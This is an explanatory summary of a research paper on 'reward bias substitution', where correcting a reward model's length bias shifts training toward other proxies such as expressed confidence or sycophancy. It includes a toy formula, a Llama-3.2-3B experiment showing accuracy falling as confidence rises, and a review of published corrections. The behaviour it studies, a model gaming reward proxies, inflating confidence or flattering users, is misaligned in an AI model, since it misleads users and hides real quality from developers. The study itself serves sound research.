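Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that correcting one bias can redirect a language model towards another. Surface proxies tend to be correlated, and when a correction stops one from raising the score, training pushes the model towards whichever others still do. The paper classifies the outcomes by their effect on the trained model's responses.

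| True quality of responses | Other proxies stay the same | Other proxies change |
|---|---|---|
| Improves | Successful correction | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No useful effect | Bias substitution |
| Gets worse | Overcorrection | Bias substitution |

A simplified version of their mathematics shows how substitution can occur even though the correction touches only length. Let *g*<sub>L</sub> and *g*<sub>C</sub> be the reward's weights on length and on expressed confidence, each measured in standard deviations. Let ρ be the correlation between the two in the starting model's responses. If both follow a bell curve, preference optimisation shifts average confidence by

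$$\beta\,(g_C + \rho\, g_L)$$

where β is again larger when the penalty for drifting is weaker. Take β = 1, *g*<sub>C</sub> = 0.5 and *g*<sub>L</sub> = 1, and suppose the correction sets *g*<sub>L</sub> to zero.

| Starting model | ρ | Shift in confidence before correction | Shift after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its hedged answers are longer | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Its confident answers are longer | +0.5 | +1 | +0.5 |

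In the first row, the reward for length had encouraged hedging, which lowered confidence, so removing that reward raises confidence. In the second row, removing the same reward makes the model less overconfident.

A benchmark of fixed responses can't reveal this difference, because it contains no information about the starting model. Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that no score based only on fixed responses can distinguish a successful correction from a contaminated success, a substitution or an overcorrection. This holds even if the benchmark includes the true quality of every response. To tell these outcomes apart, developers have to optimise against the corrected reward, then measure both quality and the other proxies in the resulting responses.

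To demonstrate substitution, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a strong reward model with penalties of different sizes for length.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, with free-form answers | 56% | 41% |

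Multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same, and sycophancy did not change significantly. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the decline.

It is less clear that the model exchanged length for confidence, because confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 15 points. The penalty may have damaged the answers directly, with the rise in confidence as a side effect. This would still count as substitution under Lamparth and colleagues' categories, which require only that quality falls and another proxy moves. The penalty was also a fixed amount per token, not an estimate of how far the reward model overvalued length. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a length penalty can have hidden harms than that pressure moves from one proxy to another.

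Published corrections can fail in a similar way. Lamparth and colleagues retested the method that estimates the effect of length on scores and subtracts it. Across all prompts on one benchmark, it reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But choosing the best of several answers depends on comparisons within a prompt, and there all four recent reward models ended up penalising length, three of them with a stronger correlation than before. The researchers also retested the correction from Fein and colleagues, which still improved results for four of five reward models.

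They then reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases. None reported enough to establish that its correction had succeeded, and none measured confidence in the responses of the optimised model. Length is also linked to sycophancy. Among 14,375 responses to Reddit users whom other users had judged to be in the wrong, those that endorsed the user were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for model and prompt. A length penalty could therefore favour sycophantic responses.

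Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking length, confidence and sycophancy with at least two different starting models. They acknowledge that this check can rule out substitution only among the features it measures. For conversational norms, it would also need to measure whether answers still address the question, which is much harder than measuring length.
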